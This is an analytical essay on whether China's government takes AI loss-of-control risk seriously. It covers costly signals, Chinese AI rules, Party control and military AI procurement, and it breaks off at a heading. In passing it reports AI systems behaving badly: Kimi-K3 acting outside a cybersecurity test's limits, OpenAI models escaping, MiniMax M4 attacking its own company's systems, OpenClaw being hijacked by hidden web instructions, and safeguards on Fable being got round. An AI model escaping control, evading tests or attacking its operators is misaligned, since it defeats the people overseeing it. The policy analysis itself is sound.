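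Xi would find it hard to tie his hands on AI, because that requires someone who can punish him for breaking a promise, and Chinese voters cannot remove him. Other Party leaders or foreign governments might punish him, but the phrase "under human control" is so vague that it would be hard for anyone to prove he had broken his word.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET. They added two types of cost to Fearon's. A government pays installment costs when it commits to a continuing expense, such as accounting for the use of AI chips in its data centres every year. It pays reducible costs up front but can earn them back, for example if making models easier to interpret leads to better products. The report also discusses companies such as Anthropic, which gave up a commercial lead by holding back its first Claude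 model until a competitor released a similar one, to avoid adding to a race.

An expensive action is poor evidence that China takes catastrophic AI risk seriously if the government had another reason to do it. China's heavy spending on internet censorship, for example, is not a sign that it fears runaway AI.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much difference this makes. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values. "Serious" here means willing to give up something substantial to reduce catastrophic AI risk.

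Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that China is serious about catastrophic AI risk. Among 100 governments that look the same from outside, 40 would then be serious and 60 would not. If 95 per cent of serious governments and 80 per cent of unserious ones would say that AI must stay under human control, then 38 serious and 48 unserious governments make the statement. China's making it therefore raises the chance that it is serious only slightly, from 40 per cent to 38 out of 86, or about 44 per cent.

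Now suppose the government takes a step that only 30 per cent of serious governments and 5 per cent of unserious ones would take. Twelve serious governments and three unserious ones take it, so the chance that the government is serious rises to 12 out of 15, or 80 per cent. If the government does not take it, 28 serious and 57 unserious governments remain, and the chance falls to about 33 per cent. The fall is small because most serious governments would not have taken the step either.

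The result depends heavily on the assumption that only 5 per cent of unserious governments would act this way. If a quarter of them would do so for another reason, such as censorship or trade, the act raises the observer's belief only to 44 per cent, the same as the statement did.

People who see China as a partner often cite many statements together. Ten independent statements, each as informative as the one in the example, would raise the belief to about 79 per cent. But Chinese officials who repeat Xi's wording are not making independent statements, so the tenth may add almost nothing to the first.

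### Chinese acts, graded

The table ranks China's main actions by how strongly they suggest that the government would make real sacrifices to prevent loss of control over AI. A low-ranked action can still be good policy.

| Act | Cost | Other likely motive | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing and assessment before release (2023) | Real, since it can delay products | Political control of content | Weak |
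| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law (2025) | Almost none | Promoting AI, general cybersecurity | Close to cheap talk |
| Loss-of-control tests in a state benchmark (February 2026) | Small | Influence over testing standards | Modest on belief, weak on sacrifice |
| Official response to OpenClaw (from February 2026) | Small | Ordinary cybersecurity | Weak |
| Official response after Kimi-K3 (from August 2026) | None visible | None needed | None so far |
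| Draft export controls on AI (October 2026) | Possibly large | Keeping technology at home, preventing cyberattacks | Weak on loss of control, better on misuse |

The filing requirement has the strongest legal force. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies must register generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and must pass a security assessment before release. *Decoding Intentions* cites registration rules for algorithms as an example of a sunk cost. But Zhang and colleagues explain that a company passes by showing, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values and does not discriminate. A government would want such a rule even if it were unaware of the risk of losing control of AI.

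The rule also misses much of the danger. According to Concordia AI, a group of Chinese legal scholars and industry experts wrote in *Science* in 2025 that Chinese regulation exempts AI research and the open-sourcing of models. A company could therefore train a dangerous system and use it internally without filing anything. But the filing system shows that Chinese regulators can delay a release, so limited capacity is a weaker excuse for not having a catastrophic-risk test.

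Passing a law can constrain a government, but the October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law is a weak signal because its new article on AI, Article 20, contains no requirement that anyone could break. The article promises state support for AI research, data and computing power, along with better ethics guidelines and risk monitoring. Concordia AI points out that it belongs to a chapter on support and promotion and gives developers no new binding duties.

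A month earlier, the standards committee TC260 issued a guide to emergency response that would cost companies more to follow. It describes response teams, drills and the reporting of serious incidents to regulators. Its example of the most serious kind of incident is AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security, and it does not mention loss of control. The same teams and reporting lines could later handle a loss of control, as Concordia AI suggests, but nothing in the guide indicates that its drafters had that in mind.

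Chinese authorities reacted more quickly to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a person's computer. It became a craze in China in early 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* traces the official response from a warning about security flaws on 5 February to a draft guide on installing, using and removing the software. In between, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which got more than a million views on one social network.

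Chinese agencies responded to OpenClaw mostly with warnings, guidance and tests of cloud platforms, and the newsletter doesn't mention a ban. Any country with a cybersecurity agency might have done the same. One of the emergency team's warnings, that OpenClaw could misread what its user wanted, comes close to the alignment problem. But the episode is better evidence of how fast Chinese agencies act when ordinary users are in danger than of concern about catastrophic risk.

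The state benchmark is the hardest of these actions to explain as censorship. On 10 February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology added tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. A regulator interested only in political content would have no reason to test whether a model deceives people. But the academy may want to influence how other countries test AI. Zhou Bowen, who chairs a new AI safety working group at TC260, has called for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, which would also help Chinese companies sell abroad.

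So far the benchmark barely counts as a costly signal. ChinAI reports that the academy invites companies to register for its tests. According to *AI Safety in China*, the academy's published results narrowed during 2025 to hallucinations and the security of coding models, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and guardrails but do not mention loss of control. The benchmark could become an installment cost if the academy ran the loss-of-control tests every year and regulators held back models that failed.

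### After Kimi-K3

In August 2026 the Chinese government had an unusually good opportunity to send a costly signal. Three weeks after Xi's speech in Shanghai, the American company Frontier Security said that Moonshot's Kimi-K3 had acted outside the limits of a cybersecurity test, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Models from American companies had done similar things, but Kimi-K3 was a leading Chinese model that developers anywhere could already use.

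Chinese officials do not appear to have responded publicly to the incident itself. The closest they came was on 15 September, when a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about American calls for a slowdown and the risk of AI-made biological weapons. According to the Chinese technology site TMTPost, the spokesman replied that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve measures against loss of control. He pointed to version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day before. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that the framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about the possibility that it might exceed human control. This warning is more specific than Xi's, but the framework is still guidance, and neither it nor the spokesman's answer was a response to Kimi-K3.

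Moonshot itself did more when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company kept the model's general coding skills and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. A model that is worse at hacking is also less able to break out of a test, so the change probably helps keep the model under control as well as prevent misuse.

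Moonshot also had a legal reason, because days earlier Beijing had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before the proposal appeared, though it may have known the proposal was coming.

The export controls could turn out to be the costliest signal on the list. The draft covers 23 technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. After reports that agencies were discussing limits on foreign downloads with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) had warned in August that such limits would make Chinese models less appealing abroad. People who see China as a rival think it publishes open-weight models to gain influence, so a real restriction would mean giving up something they believe Beijing wants.

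The proposal may not require a large sacrifice. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and online interfaces, and DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release overseas within days of the proposal, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Exempting online services makes sense for safety as well as for business, because a company can cut off a dangerous user. But the draft's stated reason for limiting hacking tools is the danger to infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems, and it would do nothing about a model that escaped control in a Chinese data centre.

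Webster argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (August 2026) that China had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. As early as 2014, Xi had called development the foundation of security, and security a precondition of development. Officials can insist on both without saying which they would give up. Open-weight releases may eventually force them to choose, and that choice would be better evidence of their priorities than any of their statements.

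### Acts that nobody has seen

The clearest costly signal would be delaying a leading Chinese model because people might lose control of it. Regulators could also make tests for loss of control a condition of filing, or limit how far companies may let AI systems develop their successors. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that Beijing had done any of these things.

Chinese companies have come closer than their government to sending costly signals. In September Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. MiniMax restricted some abilities of its M4 model, and Ma describes both MiniMax and DeepSeek as delaying release of the parameters of their most advanced models. These delays can drive users away, because developers choose open-weight models partly to run them on their own machines. But a company that delays publishing a model can still train it and use it internally,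 where a loss of control could also begin.

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December comes nearest to tying a company's hands. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, explains that DeepSeek will test each model it plans to publish without the filters that protect its online service, and will then place the model in one of three tiers for each risk:

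- **L1:** The model is less capable in that area than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it after the usual safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must carry out further analysis, and an ethics committee must approve the release.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish it only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

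The tiers depend on what other companies have already released. That is reasonable for misuse, since a new model gives criminals little help if they can already download a better one. It works less well for loss of control, because each additional system that people cannot restrain is a danger in itself. The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and staff, and outside experts join when needed. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

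Chinese developers may have had fewer occasions to delay a model. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk Americans were debating, and said that Chinese companies might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". If he is right, even a Chinese government that took the risk seriously would seldom have had reason to delay a model, so the lack of a delay is weaker evidence of its views than in the worked example. This explanation was already less convincing by the end of 2026. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Kimi-K3 until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026), and MiniMax had seen its own model attack the company's systems.

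### What secrecy could hide

A more general objection is that China may already have made sacrifices that outsiders cannot see. An official could phone a company and tell it to hold back a model, and neither would have much reason to announce it. The company would not want customers to know its product was dangerous, and the government might not want Washington to know how capable the model was. DeepSeek's unpublished tests show that some safety work stays private.

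If outsiders in the worked example learn of only one costly act in three and see none, their estimate of the chance that China is serious falls from 40 per cent to about 38, instead of 33. With that much secrecy, the lack of visible sacrifices is hardly evidence that China isn't serious.

Some acts are much harder to hide than others, though. Regulators cannot secretly require hundreds of companies to test for loss of control, because the companies have to know the rule to follow it. Secrecy is therefore a good explanation for why China has not announced that it stopped a particular training run, but a poor one for why its binding rules do not require tests for catastrophic risk.

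A sacrifice that China makes in secret may make the world safer, but it does not reassure foreigners. If China wants cooperation and has already made such sacrifices, it has a reason to reveal at least some of them. Secrecy could equally hide reckless projects, so an observer who assumes hidden caution should also allow for hidden risk-taking.

### The same test for the United States

The American government's signals of concern about loss of control are not much stronger than China's. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown and written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His administration does review frontier models before release, under a system that is nominally voluntary but forceful in practice, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Fortune reports that it also put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers at Amazon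 found a way round Fable's safeguards. Limiting sales of a leading American company's best models is costly. But the controls were temporary, and a government worried only about hackers and foreign rivals would also have had good reason to impose them.

State governments have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. New York has passed a similar law. Censorship cannot explain these laws, and Zhang and colleagues find no equivalent requirement in China. But the laws show what two states will accept, not what the federal government will. A December 2025 executive order opposed state regulation of AI, though Zhang and colleagues say that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress.

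American companies have delayed training for safety reasons, the kind of act most conspicuously missing in China. According to Liu, OpenAI paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Both companies also have reason to impress investors, customers and regulators, but losing training time sets a company back in a close race. An official in Beijing could reasonably treat these delays as evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic take safety seriously and still doubt that the White House does, since it ordered neither delay.

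## Does the Party's priority on control make it wary of uncontrollable AI?

The Chinese Communist Party tolerates no rival centre of power, and some observers infer that it would never tolerate AI it could not control. This argument does not depend on trusting Beijing's statements about safety. In their view, Xi Jinping would hold back from dangerous AI for the same reason he keeps generals, tycoons and the internet under Party control, because anything strong enough to defy the Party threatens it.

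The best support for the argument is China's crackdown on its technology companies from 2020 to 2022. Regulators halted Ant Group's stock market listing at the last moment, fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. Singer and Sheehan write that the government hesitated little before ruining whole industries worth tens of billions of dollars, such as private tutoring. None of these companies had challenged the Party's rule. A leadership that treated them so harshly would presumably be at least as hard on an AI system that deceived its operators.

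But a wish for control can also be a reason to build powerful AI. During the same crackdown, Chinese companies that made facial recognition and surveillance systems led the world market, and the state eagerly used their products. The Party would see a very capable AI system as adding to its power for as long as the system seemed obedient. Leaders might also fear that an American superintelligence would leave them with no control at all. The argument therefore depends on whether they see advanced AI as a possible rival or as a tool. According to Xinhua, Xi said in Shanghai that AI should become a "trusted tool" of humanity.

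### Three kinds of control

A government can try to control what AI says to people, who owns and uses it, and what the system itself does. Success at one does not ensure success at the others. A chatbot that repeats the official line on Taiwan might still resist being shut down. A company could keep its best model in a guarded data centre, vet everyone who works on it, and still fail to stop it from escaping.

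Chinese officials often treat the three kinds of control as one subject, and the Chinese word for "control" makes this easy. According to a glossary from Tsinghua CISS, to control something in ordinary Chinese means to steer it, dominate it and keep it within bounds. A censor, a shareholder and an engineer could all use the word in that sense. In a July 2026 article, Xinhua reporters used Xi's phrase about human control as a heading and listed the revised Cybersecurity Law, rules on deepfakes and generative AI, and ethics standards as steps China had taken to achieve it. Earlier in the article they imagined machines that begin to "think autonomously", but the dangers they went on to describe were biased algorithms, filter bubbles and misuse of data.

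The table sorts the main measures that Singer and Sheehan describe.

| Measure | What it requires | What the state controls |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm rules (2022) | Companies register algorithms and promote "positive energy" | What AI shows people |
| Deepfake rules (2023) | Labels on synthetic media, real names for users | What AI shows people, and who uses it |
| Generative AI rules (2023) | Standards for training data and answers, assessment before release | What AI says |
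| Labelling rules (2025) | Visible and hidden marks on AI-generated content | What AI shows people |
| Digital IDs (planned in 2025) | Users prove their identity through a central state system | Who uses online services |
| Oversight of DeepSeek (2025) | Officials reportedly screen investors and warn off headhunters | Who owns and works on AI |

None of these measures mainly addresses whether people can restrain an AI system that acts against their wishes, a concern that appears only in guidance and voluntary tests. The existing rules could still make stricter ones easier to introduce. Singer and Sheehan point out that officials at the internet regulator learned from the early regulations what information to ask AI companies for and which interventions were technically feasible.

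Tighter control over companies could also make their models less safe. Chinese developers used to be largely free to set their own frontier safety policies, but Singer and Sheehan think closer Party attention may make them hesitate to depart from what they believe officials want. The authorities have also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, so that they don't give away sensitive information. This cuts them off from many of the people who study how to keep AI under control.

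### Chen Yixin's list of dangers

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the internet regulator's magazine. His ministry is responsible for intelligence and counter-espionage. Chen named six dangers, in this order:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and stir up conflict.
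2. AI makes it much easier to find software flaws and attack critical infrastructure. Chen gave Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data by entering it into foreign AI products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI use blacklists, technology controls and closed models to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions put strain on social order, while laws lag behind.
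6. AI changes warfare, and whoever has the better algorithms gains the initiative.

The list does not include an AI system escaping human control. In most of the six cases, the danger comes from people, usually foreigners, who use AI against China. The fifth item, on automated decisions, comes closest to describing a machine that misbehaves, but Chen's complaint is that nobody can tell who is responsible for the decisions. Under the third, he mentions the OpenClaw agent and worries that someone could remotely take over its access to a user's device. A safety researcher would also ask what the agent might do with that access on its own.

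Chen's ministry knows about that danger. In a popular article translated by the newsletter Sinocism, it told the public about the escape of OpenAI's models in July and wrote that people must think seriously about AI safety once AI can "act on its own". So Chen probably left the subject out because he ranked it lower or thought it belonged to other agencies. His ministry's staff hunt spies, so he would naturally focus on espionage. The ministry's priorities have changed somewhat, though. Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a law firm's summary of an earlier ministry article from November 2023, lists data theft, cyberattacks, and economic and military dangers. By 2026, when more than 500 million people in China used AI products, Chen put threats to the political system first.

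Western readers mostly took the essay as evidence of what the Party fears. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, published in the French review *Le Grand Continent*, Halter (2026) wrote that the Party worries above all about its control of the political process. Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, warned that AI could mass-produce persuasive, human-sounding arguments and so weaken the Party's hold on public opinion, but added that China still planned to advance on every front in AI. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported both the warnings about stability and Beijing's refusal to slow down.

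Xi had publicly raised loss of control over AI two months before Halter wrote that Chinese leaders, unlike their American and European counterparts, had stayed discreet about runaway AI, so Halter's claim goes too far. The Party didn't keep the subject from ordinary readers either. Three days before Chen's essay appeared, a state news site carried a *Global Times* report on warnings from Anthropic researchers, with a headline about AI destroying humanity, as Cowhig noted in a separate post. Censors could easily have removed the report if they thought this idea threatened stability.

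Chen's remedies may matter more than his list. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he asked for stronger security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks and warn of them early, and faster work on laws covering AI research and development as well as its use. Current regulation exempts research, so a law that covered it could for the first time apply to a dangerous system before its release. Chen did not say whether he meant such systems, and he also wrote that innovation should be the driving force of AI policy, with security as the baseline.

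Some people closer to the Party's own institutions want it to prepare for worse outcomes. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, complains in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* that existing research treats AI as an ordinary social risk. Weng asks planners to imagine an AI "Chernobyl", set safety thresholds, study worst cases and build in backup systems. A student's paper has no official authority, but it shows that someone at the Party's leading school could make this argument in the Party's own vocabulary.

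### The case that the Party makes accidents likelier

The American analyst Bill Drexel thinks the Party's way of governing makes an AI disaster more likely, whatever its leaders want. He and Hannah Kelley made this case in the *Foreign Affairs* article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), which also begins from Chernobyl. Drexel developed it with Caleb Withers in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a CNAS report. Drexel and Withers judge that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe starting in China is unusually high and that few people appreciate this.

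Drexel and Withers start their argument with China's appetite for risk. The state rewards scientists and companies for rapid breakthroughs, and leading figures in Chinese AI have long taken pride in how much risk the government will accept. Drexel and Withers see troubling parallels between the drive for AI leadership by 2030 and earlier state-led rushes that ended badly, from the Great Leap Forward to the commercial satellite launch industry. The Chinese public also appeared enthusiastic in a 2022 Ipsos survey, where it was the most optimistic about AI of any country surveyed. However, public enthusiasm is weak evidence of how carefully engineers test their models, and Ipsos's Chinese respondents were more urban and educated than the population as a whole.

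Drexel and Withers also argue that officials who report an accident may damage their careers, and that censors then keep the details from people who could learn from them. As a result, small failures go uncorrected and leaders hear about large ones late. They add that countries which believe they are slightly behind in a technology race have historically taken the greatest risks to catch up. They accept that some awareness of AI safety had begun to appear in China, but they do not think it outweighs these habits.

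The early handling of Covid-19, one of their cases, fits the argument about bad news well. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, Beijing built an online system that let hospitals report outbreaks directly to national health officials. When the new virus appeared in Wuhan, local officials made hospitals get their approval before reporting cases, so the system did not give the intended warning. Police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in early January 2020 for alerting colleagues. National leaders also delayed. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS, according to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained. The leadership did not warn the public until 20 January.

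Nobody in Beijing wanted an epidemic, so the case is evidence against the idea that fear of disorder makes the Party safe. The monitoring platform Chen wants would depend on honest reports from companies and local officials, who would have similar reasons to hide a failure.

Covid is a less exact guide to AI in other ways. China has only a handful of leading AI developers, and they can report to Beijing without going through city and provincial governments. Some bad news about AI has also come out. MiniMax disclosed that its M4 model could attack the company's own systems, and state agencies publicised OpenClaw's flaws within weeks, though neither disclosure embarrassed a senior official. The government can also act forcefully once it decides to, as it did on 23 January 2020 when it sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. But an AI system could do serious damage in less than the six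 days that passed between the private warning about Covid and the public one.

The satellite launch industry gives Drexel's argument weaker support. In February 1996, a new Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed beside a village near the Xichang launch site. China said six people died, but some foreign witnesses suspected many more. Foreign insurers nevertheless demanded an outside review of the failure, and after one more lost satellite that August, China's Long March rockets flew for more than a decade without another failed launch. Engineers can evidently learn from an accident the state hides from the public, at least when they need to satisfy foreign customers and insurers. Chinese AI companies that want foreign business may face similar pressure, although no insurer can yet keep an AI model off the market.

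### When control tightens and when it loosens

Singer and Sheehan found that the Party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak, which gives some support to Drexel's claim about countries that feel behind. China's economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021, in the middle of the crackdown on technology companies. Growth fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and youth unemployment passed 21 per cent the following summer.

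The effect on the generative AI rules was quick. In April 2023 the internet regulator published a draft that required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and answers, a standard that no language model could meet. Chinese scholars met and published specific proposals to soften it, while Baidu, which had just released a chatbot to invited users, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final version in July adopted many of their suggestions. The economic planning agency signed it second, after the regulator, and Chinese officials treat the order of signatures as a measure of influence. Beijing also put off a comprehensive AI law. The regulator registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

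Control over what people read and hear is central to the Party's hold on power, yet officials relaxed it within three months to help companies catch up. They would probably be at least as willing to relax rules against losing control of AI, which have fewer defenders in the bureaucracy. If so, pressure to catch up with the United States would make China less careful when it was taking the biggest risks.

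Singer and Sheehan offer another, more reassuring explanation for the easing. Officials may have relaxed the rules partly because they decided the danger was smaller than they had thought. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so an unapproved answer about Tiananmen does not spread like a viral post. The same reasoning would not apply to a system that escaped control, because a single failure might affect everyone.

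Since DeepSeek's success in 2025, officials have tightened control mainly over who owns and uses AI, most recently by proposing export limits in October 2026.

### How the argument has fared

By December 2026, China had no binding rules on how AI systems behave and had put no visible pressure on companies that planned to let AI improve itself. Both would be expected if the Party would never accept an uncontrollable machine. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that AI would take over part of AI research, and Beijing did not publicly object. Officials also did not respond publicly to the Kimi-K3 incident. The Party has acted much more consistently against people who might use AI to weaken it. Its priority on control therefore explains China's rules on content and ownership well, but so far gives little indication of how China would treat a system that acted on its own.

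A weaker version of the argument could still be right. The Party let Alibaba grow for two decades before it decided the company had become too powerful, and then moved against it within months. Leaders who came to see an AI system as a rival might act just as suddenly. But regulators could safely wait with Alibaba because its managers still obeyed them when they acted. An order from the Party might come too late to stop an AI system that had already escaped human control.

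## What Chinese military AI writing and practice show

The Communist Party commands China's armed forces directly and expects AI to make them much stronger. Military AI is therefore a good place to look for signs that a leadership so attached to control will hold back a technology it cannot fully trust. Outsiders must rely on official slogans, military journals, thousands of purchasing notices and a few diplomatic statements.

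### Intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the Chinese military's term for war in which AI is used throughout weapons, command and decision-making. In Chinese doctrine, it is the last of three overlapping stages of modernising the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Mechanization introduces advanced machinery, and informatization connects it through networks and data. Intelligentization adds AI to analyse the data, so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely.

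Xi Jinping has backed intelligentization since at least 2017, when he told a Party congress that the PLA should speed it up. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, notes that the 2019 defence white paper and the 14th Five-Year Plan took up the same theme. But the PLA has not published an official concept for fighting an intelligentized war, and Bresnick thinks it keeps the definitions vague on purpose. Although the goal is settled policy, how much authority a machine should have is still debated, at least in public.

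Fear of falling behind is part of the motive. The PLA was late to adopt information technology, and Kania found that it feared another "generational gap" with the American military. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" In his congressional testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) likewise said that Beijing considers the stages necessary to keep pace with changes in warfare.

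The PLA expects to win a modern war by paralysing the networks, sensors and command systems that connect an enemy's forces. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that AI would help it find the weak points and hit them first. Speed is therefore central to the plan, and people are often the slowest part of a military system.

### Writers who expected combat to outrun people

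Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* draws on Chinese official plans, media commentary, patents, technical journals, articles by military and civilian scholars, and conversations with PLA academics. Kania found that some military thinkers expected a "singularity" (奇点) on the battlefield, when human minds could no longer keep up with the pace of combat. They did not mean that machines would surpass people in general, and the report covers only narrow AI, such as image recognition and drone swarms.

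They argue that if one side's machines can find a target and choose a weapon in seconds, an opponent who waits for a person to approve each step will probably lose. Commanders would therefore have to move from being "in the loop", taking part in each decision, to being "on the loop", supervising and keeping the final authority.

The AlphaGo program's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol influenced this thinking more than any war did. The PLA held high-level seminars on the match, and influential strategists concluded that AI could become integral to command. The comparison between Go and war is weak because commanders cannot see the whole battlefield the way Go players can see the whole board.

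Kania did not find that the PLA had decided to hand combat over to machines. It had no formal AI strategy in 2017, its officers probably disagreed with each other, and she thought full autonomy unlikely in the near future. She also saw that the PLA's habits of command could either encourage or discourage autonomy. Senior officers like to keep decisions at the top, and some use modern communications to give orders directly to units several levels below them. An officer who distrusts subordinates might welcome a machine that replaces their judgement, or might be just as unwilling to delegate to it.

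The labels on Chinese weapons do not show how far the PLA has gone. Kania's later study, *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), found that weapons described or advertised as "autonomous" or "intelligentized" drew on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that their sophistication was difficult to judge.

### Worry in the military journals

Sam Bresnick of CSET searched a large Chinese database for articles published from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". He read 130 relevant articles and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of those, defence industry researchers wrote 16 and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 had other authors or gave no affiliation. These writers were addressing other Chinese specialists in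 Chinese, so they had little reason to shape their arguments for foreign readers.

Many of them were excited about AI, much like the writers Kania had read. They expected better targeting, faster decisions and fewer people on the battlefield. But they did not trust the AI they had. They complained that neural networks gave no reasons for their outputs, could be fooled by an enemy with doctored inputs, and could not tell combatants from civilians. Some warned against using such opaque systems in nuclear command or early warning. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought that emerging technologies could make pre-emptive strikes and arms races more likely and escalation harder to control. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* describes the fear as one of rapid and uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war.

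They also worried about more ordinary problems with data and testing. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training its systems. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data existed only on paper. Others pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and that China lacked good testing standards. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead.

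Bresnick does not claim that these authors influence the PLA, and his sample cannot show how common their worries are. He selected the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, and search terms such as "strategic stability" are likely to find articles by people who think about danger. Some engineers may also have stressed technical problems to get funding to solve them. But open criticism of the PLA can damage an author's career, and censors can remove whole publications, so Chinese experts may be more worried than they say in the journals.

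The fears expressed in the journals are compatible with the earlier predictions that war will become too fast for human decisions. Most of the writers Bresnick studied seem to have expected this change and feared its consequences. They called AI a "double-edged sword" but still favoured developing it, because they thought it gave the PLA its best chance of winning.

### What the PLA asks companies to supply

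Purchasing notices are better evidence of the PLA's priorities than journal articles because they show what it will pay for. Probasco and colleagues used keywords and a language model to identify more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset themselves.

The PLA wanted AI for nearly every military task that Probasco and colleagues examined, from tracking ships and submarines to producing deepfakes. Several requests were for systems that would read news and social media, predict political events and help commanders plan a response. Another was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA especially wants software that supports decisions because it lacks confidence in its own officers. If they are right, distrust of subordinates has so far made the PLA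 more willing to rely on machines, which is one of the two possibilities Kania raised.

Most of the projects were small, many had to be finished within three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, so they look like experiments. The notices do not show whether the products worked or any unit adopted them, and the PLA would not advertise its most secret projects.

Requests for specific Chinese-made language models became prominent in 2025. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. They note that this is a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters reviewed some of the material but could not verify all the tenders (Taipei Times, 2025).

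McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, give examples of what PLA units asked for in 2025:

| Request | Intended use |
|---|---|
| System using a DeepSeek model (August) | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and comparison of images |
| Cyber range linked to DeepSeek and other large models (March) | Training in cybersecurity, including "intelligent attack" |
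| Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen models (May) | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling |

Other requests were for DeepSeek-based systems to command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack". McFaul and Bresnick use this evidence to argue for tighter limits on American chips, as some American AI companies do. The notices support their claim that the PLA benefits from civilian AI, but provide little evidence about loss of control. A model that translates documents is unlikely to escape human control. The cyber range is more worrying, since hacking skills also help a model escape.

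Chinese military researchers have criticised DeepSeek's models too. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy thought that R1 was too large for small drones and that V3 sometimes gave unstable or high-risk advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Others feared that "black-box" reasoning would weaken human oversight of lethal operations. Supporters of wide deployment proposed watermarks, stronger login checks and a shared verification system. Those measures would help against spies and saboteurs, but would not stop an untampered model from choosing the wrong target. Cheung and Lau also found that the institutions backing DeepSeek wanted oversight measures that preserve human authority.

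### Autonomous weapons and the summits on military AI

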